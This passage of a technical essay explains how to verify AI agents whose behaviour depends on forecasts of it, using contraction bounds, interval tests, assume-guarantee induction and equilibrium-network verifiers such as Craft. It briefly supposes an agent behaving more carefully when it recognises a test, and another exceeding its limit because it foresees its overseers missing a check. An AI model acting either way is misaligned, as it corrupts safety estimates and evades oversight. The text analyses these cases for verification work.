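An enclosure can also be non-empty when there is no fixed point, as with the deterministic contrarian agent. On a small interval around its threshold of 1/2, the agent's responses are 0 and 1. An analysis that stores only intervals replaces these with [0, 1] and keeps the small interval. A proof about the small interval then covers no consistent forecast. To prove that a closed interval X contains a fixed point, the verifier can check that g is continuous and that g(X) lies inside X, then apply Brouwer's theorem.

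A more important limitation for safety is that the pieces left after splitting cover the fixed points but not the behaviour of a system that never settles. For the response 1 − p, splitting isolates the fixed point 1/2, but a forecaster who keeps republishing the last observed frequency may never reach it. A verifier who relies on splitting therefore needs separate evidence that the system is at a fixed point.

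### Measuring the distance to a unique fixed point

Banach's contraction theorem supplies some of that evidence. Let g map a closed interval X to itself, and suppose that for some number L below 1,

|g(p) − g(q)| ≤ L · |p − q| for all p and q in X.

For a smooth map, L is the largest absolute slope. The map cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. Repeated forecasting converges to the only fixed point, p*, because each round multiplies the distance to p* by at most L.

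The theorem also turns the residual r = |p − g(p)|, which a developer can measure, into a bound on the distance from p to p*, which a developer cannot see:

1. |p − p*| ≤ |p − g(p)| + |g(p) − p*|.
2. Since p* = g(p*), the last term is |g(p) − g(p*)|, which is at most L · |p − p*|.
3. So |p − p*| ≤ r + L · |p − p*|, and therefore |p − p*| ≤ r/(1 − L).

If the residual r is 0.02 and L is 0.5, the prediction is within 0.04 of the fixed point. On the turnout map, a forecast of 0.52 produces a turnout of 0.54, so the residual is 0.02, but the forecast is about 0.013 from the fixed point. The bound is exact for the map 0.3 + 0.5p, where a forecast of 0.56 also has a residual of 0.02 and is 0.04 from the fixed point at 0.6.

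When L is not below 1, a small residual does not guarantee that a forecast is close to a fixed point. For g(p) = min(1, p + 0.01), the forecast 0 has a residual of 0.01, but the fixed point is 1. A slope slightly below 1 barely helps. The map 0.01 + 0.99p is a contraction with L = 0.99, and the forecast 0 again has a residual of 0.01. The bound on its distance from the fixed point is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, and the fixed point is again 1.

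Agents that react sharply to forecasts fail Banach's condition. The agent that acts with probability g(p) = 1/(1 + exp((p − 0.3)/0.01)) has a slope of about −21 at its fixed point near 0.308. An interval test by R. Krawczyk still proves that the fixed point exists and is the only one nearby:

1. Let F(p) = p − g(p), which is zero exactly at the fixed points. Take an approximate solution p₀ = 0.308 and an interval around it, X = [0.307, 0.309].
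2. Calculate F(p₀), which is about −0.002, and a range that contains the slope of F everywhere in X, which is 21.5 to 23.2. Choose a number Y close to 1 divided by that slope, such as 0.045.
3. Using interval arithmetic, calculate K = p₀ − Y · F(p₀) + (1 − Y · F′(X)) · (X − p₀). The result lies within [0.3080, 0.3082].
4. K lies inside X, so X contains exactly one fixed point of g, and it lies in K.

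The proof replaces g with the map p − Y · F(p), which has the same fixed points. This map sends X into K, which lies inside X, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Its slope is below 0.05 throughout X, so the fixed point is unique by Banach's theorem.

The test also works for many unknowns, with matrices in place of F′ and Y. According to *Certified algebraic curve projections by path tracking* (2025), Krawczyk introduced the calculation, Moore used it to prove that a solution exists, and Rump added uniqueness. *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees* (2026) gives a proof in which Y can be any matrix. A bad Y can make the test fail but cannot make it certify something false, so an untrusted program can search for the solution and a small trusted one can check it. *Scalar-Stepsize Nonuniform Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) certifies that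 exactly one solution in nine unknowns lies within 10⁻³⁰ of the approximate one in every coordinate, as part of a counterexample about a reinforcement-learning method.

A proof that a fixed point is unique within an interval is easy to mistake for a proof that it is the only one. In the handover example, a verifier can prove that the interval from 0 to 0.1 contains exactly one consistent forecast, the safe one. The two consistent forecasts at which the agent breaks the rule lie outside that interval. A sound argument has to cover the whole range of predictions, showing for each part either that it contains no consistent forecast or that the specification holds there.

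A developer can also change the system until only one fixed point remains. One way is to smooth the agent's choice, so that it continues with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(p − 0.6)/0.5)) instead of always taking the better option. The slope is then at most 0.5, so there is only one fixed point, at about 0.40, but this exceeds the limit of 0.1. Changing how the crew prepares works better. If the crew prepares for solo operation with probability p/2 instead of p, continuing is worth at most 0.5 to the original agent, which is less than the 0.6 it gets for handing over. The agent then hands over whatever the forecast is, and the enclosure shrinks from [0, 1] to the single value 0 in one step.

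### Leaving room for error

So far the map g has been exactly right, but a real self-model is not. Suppose that after a forecast p the real behaviour can differ from the predicted g(p) by up to ε. The enclosure stays sound if the verifier widens it by ε on both sides in every round. For the turnout map with ε = 0.05, the intervals are

[0, 1] → [0.25, 0.85] → [0.325, 0.725] → [0.3875, 0.6875],

and they approach [0.433, 0.633]. This is the fixed point plus or minus 0.1, which is ε/(1 − L). The errors can vary from round to round, and the behaviour still ends up within any chosen distance of that range.

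Suppose the self-model in the handover example predicts that the agent never continues when the forecast is 0, but the real agent continues by mistake on up to 8% of nights. Forecasts between 0 and 0.08 are far below 0.6, so the agent's intention does not change and it still continues on at most 8% of nights. The rule holds with 0.02 to spare. If mistakes occurred on up to 12% of nights, the agent could break the rule even at its safe fixed point.

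The argument depends on the value of ε, which testing can estimate. If the agent hands over on 36 nights out of 36, a mistake rate above 8% is implausible at the 95% level, because 0.92³⁶ is just under 5%. Measuring an arbitrary probability to within 0.05 with the same confidence takes about 740 independent runs by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. The agent's own reports can't replace these runs, because language models predicted their measured behaviour poorly.

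Test results carry over to deployment only if the test nights are independent and resemble deployment nights. An agent that behaves more carefully when it recognises a test would make ε look too small. The verifier also needs ε to hold for every forecast in the enclosure, but tests cover only some of them. If the slope of the real response is at most 0.5, a forecast that lies 0.05 from a tested one can change the behaviour by at most 0.025. Without a limit on the slope, the response could jump and return between two tested forecasts, and no finite number of tests would rule this out.

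Engineers can sometimes enforce the bound ε instead of measuring it, by adding a monitor that compares predictions with behaviour and switches to a simple fallback controller when they differ by more than ε. This works only if one bad action is tolerable, since the monitor detects the gap after the agent has acted.

### Predictions that depend only on the past

Circular reasoning is also safe when each prediction depends only on what has already happened. Such reasoning arises when engineers verify a system part by part, because each part may meet its guarantee only as long as the others meet theirs. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe this mutual dependence as a known source of unsoundness. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, worked out when reasoning this way is valid.

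In their example, one process repeatedly sets a variable c to the current value of d, and another repeatedly sets d to the current value of c. Both variables start at 0. The first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is, and the second guarantees the reverse. Neither can guarantee anything alone, but together they do keep both variables at 0. The proof is an induction on time:

1. Both guarantees hold in the first state.
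2. If both have held for the first n states, then each process has seen only zeros from the other. Its next value is therefore 0 too, so both guarantees hold for the first n + 1 states.

Abadi and Lamport's general condition is that a guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption it rests on. The induction fails if two parts can break their guarantees in the same step, so the proof must also show, for each pair, that no single step breaks both.

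Now suppose that c and d satisfy the equations c = d and d = c at the same instant. If d is 0 then c is still 0, and if c is 0 then d is still 0. But c = d = 1 also satisfies the equations, so it does not follow that both are 0. The same problem arises with the fleet of cars that drive at the speed they predict for one another. "Each car stays at 50 km/h if the others do" is true, but it is also true with 150 km/h in place of 50.

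If each car instead copies the speed that the others had one second earlier, and all start at 50 km/h, induction proves that they stay at 50. But the proof assumes perfect copying. If every car drives 1% faster than the speed it copies, the fleet reaches 100 km/h after 70 seconds. Contraction limits this drift. Suppose each car drives at 5 + 0.9v, where v is the speed one second earlier. The only fixed point is 50, and if each car errs by at most 1 km/h, the fleet stays within 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 km/h of it.

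The same method works for the handover agent. Suppose the crew prepares for solo operation tonight exactly when the agent continued alone last night, and an engineer makes the agent hand over on the first night. After each handover, the crew does not prepare, so continuing is worth 0 and the agent hands over again. By induction it hands over every night, so this starting state leads to the safe fixed point.

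A single fault undoes this. If it makes the agent continue one night, the crew prepares for the next, so continuing is then worth 1 and the agent continues every night from then on. A crew that prepares only if the agent continued on most of the last 30 nights would not react to an isolated fault.

The argument fails for an agent that plans ahead, even if the agent has no fault. It can continue once, earn nothing that night, and earn 1 instead of 0.6 on every later night. If it values each night at γ times the night before, continuing from the start is worth γ/(1 − γ) and always handing over is worth 0.6/(1 − γ), so continuing is better when γ exceeds 0.6. The agent's choice tonight then depends on its prediction of its own later choices, so the circularity returns. The induction is sound for an agent that cares only about the current night, so the verifier also has to prove that the agent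 does.

Prediction also weakens an argument that Abadi and Lamport give about how to write guarantees. The obvious form is "if the environment always meets its assumption, the system always meets its guarantee". This sentence stays true if the system breaks its guarantee today and the environment breaks its assumption tomorrow. Abadi and Lamport thought this loophole unimportant in practice, because to use it a system would have to know in advance that an environment it does not control was going to fail. An agent that forecasts people well may know this often enough for the loophole to matter. If it correctly expects the crew to skip a check tomorrow, it can exceed its limit tonight without making the sentence false. For such an agent, a verifier should require the stronger form, in which the guarantee must hold until after the assumption fails.

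The method works for requirements of the form "at every time" but not for "eventually", as the copying example shows. If the guarantees are "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1", each process keeps its guarantee if the other does, but both variables stay at 0 forever. The agents who each left the button to a successor made the same error. Adding a deadline exposes the error, because a process that copies a missed deadline misses it too, so it does not keep its guarantee one step longer than the other process.

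### Networks defined by a fixed point

Verifiers already prove properties of neural networks whose output is a fixed point. An ordinary network passes its input x through a fixed number of layers. An equilibrium network instead has a hidden state z that satisfies z = f(x, z), as if the same layer were repeated forever. Such a z need not exist, and there may be several. One type, the monotone operator equilibrium network, avoids both problems by restricting the weights. Its weight matrix has the form

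W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, P and Q are any square matrices, and m is a positive number. Every input then has exactly one fixed point.

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, built a verifier for these networks called Craft. It asks whether a network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one:

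1. Start from the fixed point for the given image.
2. Apply a sound abstract version of one step of the solver, the algorithm that finds fixed points, to all the nearby images at once. Repeat this until the new set of hidden states lies inside the previous one.
3. This set then contains the fixed point for every nearby image. A solver that starts inside it never leaves and always converges, so its limit is inside too.
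4. Tighten the set with more steps, and check that every state in it leads to the correct answer.

Step 3 relies on convergence to a unique fixed point, which the form of W guarantees. The solver takes small damped steps because repeating the layer can diverge even when the fixed point is unique. Standard abstract interpretation would also cover all the states on the way to the fixed point. In Müller and colleagues' two-neuron example, this makes the result too loose to prove the answer, while Craft proves it.

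The table gives results for the first 100 test images of each kind. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could vary by up to 0.05 in the handwritten digits and by up to 2/255 in the photographs.

| Images and network | Hidden units | Correct | Correct even under attack | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 40 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 |
| Digits, fully connected | 200 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 |
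| Digits, convolutional | 648 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 200 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 800 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 |

Craft found an enclosure for all 100 images in every row, so when it failed to certify an image, either the enclosure was too loose or the answer really does change. On the smallest network, the best earlier method certified 18 images and took 196 seconds for each. Certification also depends heavily on the enclosure's shape. Craft's usual shapes record both the range of each hidden unit and how the units vary together. When Müller and colleagues allowed only plain boxes, which record just the separate ranges, Craft certified nothing on a network with 87 units.

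They also trained a network with 100 hidden units to advise an aircraft on avoiding another, and proved that its advice is constant within regions that together cover 82.8% of the relevant inputs. Most of the remaining inputs lie along the boundaries where the advice has to change, but one small pocket is in the middle of a region where the network provably recommends a strong right turn.

Later work applies similar conditions to controllers. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) replaces every weight with its absolute value and requires the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to be below 1. The network then has a unique fixed point, and a matrix version of the factor 1/(1 − L) limits how fast its output can change. For example, if the absolute weights are 0.3 and 0.4 in the first row and 0.2 and 0.1 in the second, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5, so the condition holds.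 *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) extends stability proofs for whole control systems to equilibrium networks, provided the networks have unique solutions. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) identifies the existence of solutions as a key challenge for these networks and contraction as a natural tool for addressing it.

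Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, give a calculable margin for error when the weights W are rounded to fit on small devices. They prove that the fixed point stays unique as long as rounding changes W by less than m, with both measured in suitable units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, m was 0.227 and rounding to 8 bits changed W by 0.035, so the fixed point can move by at most 0.035/(0.227 − 0.035), or about 18% of its size. The solver diverged at three and four bits and converged at five or more, but training the network with the rounding in place made four bits work. Li and colleagues also show that if each solver step has an error of at most δ, the result ends up within δ/(1 − r) of the fixed point, where r is the factor by which a step shrinks distances.

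Networks with several fixed points need an additional rule for choosing one. Without it, as Borisevich (2026) notes in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, the network does not define a function from inputs to outputs. Borisevich's method starts from a known fixed point for one input and tracks it as the input gradually changes to the one of interest. Where two fixed points merge and disappear, the slope is exactly 1 in some direction, so no contraction proof can work there. The method can follow the curve of fixed points around such a turn, but the user has to specify a starting point, a direction and where to stop. The algorithm returns either a certified answer or "inconclusive", and the proof assistant Lean has checked the mathematical core. The experiments only illustrate the training method, so they don't measure how often certification succeeds.

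### What a general agent lacks

All of these proofs start from an explicit map. The weights are on file, so a program can calculate the slope or the margin m. The handover agent's response map also depends on the crew. If the agent's policy were a small network that read the forecast as a number, a verifier could bound its slope, say by 0.8. If the crew's response had a slope of at most 0.5, the loop's slope would be at most 0.4. The bound on the policy would be proven, but the bound on the crew would rest on observations of people, whose habits change. An agent that reads forecasts as text, or works them out for itself, has no single numerical input whose effect a verifier could bound.

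An equilibrium network's output is by definition the fixed point, and a solver with a convergence proof finds it. A self-model's fixed point is instead a claim about what an agent will do, and the agent does not have to run the solver. A safety specification also has to hold in every situation that the agent can reach, whereas Craft proves that a label stays the same for images very close to a given one, in networks whose hidden state has at most 800 numbers.

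A developer can supply some of the missing conditions by restricting the agent or the people around it, as with the crew that prepares with probability p/2. The most extreme restriction is to make the agent's action independent of any forecast of its own behaviour. The response map is then constant, so L = 0 and the only fixed point is the action itself. The verifier still has to prove that the agent's code carries out that action, but this is an ordinary verification problem that requires no fixed-point theorem.
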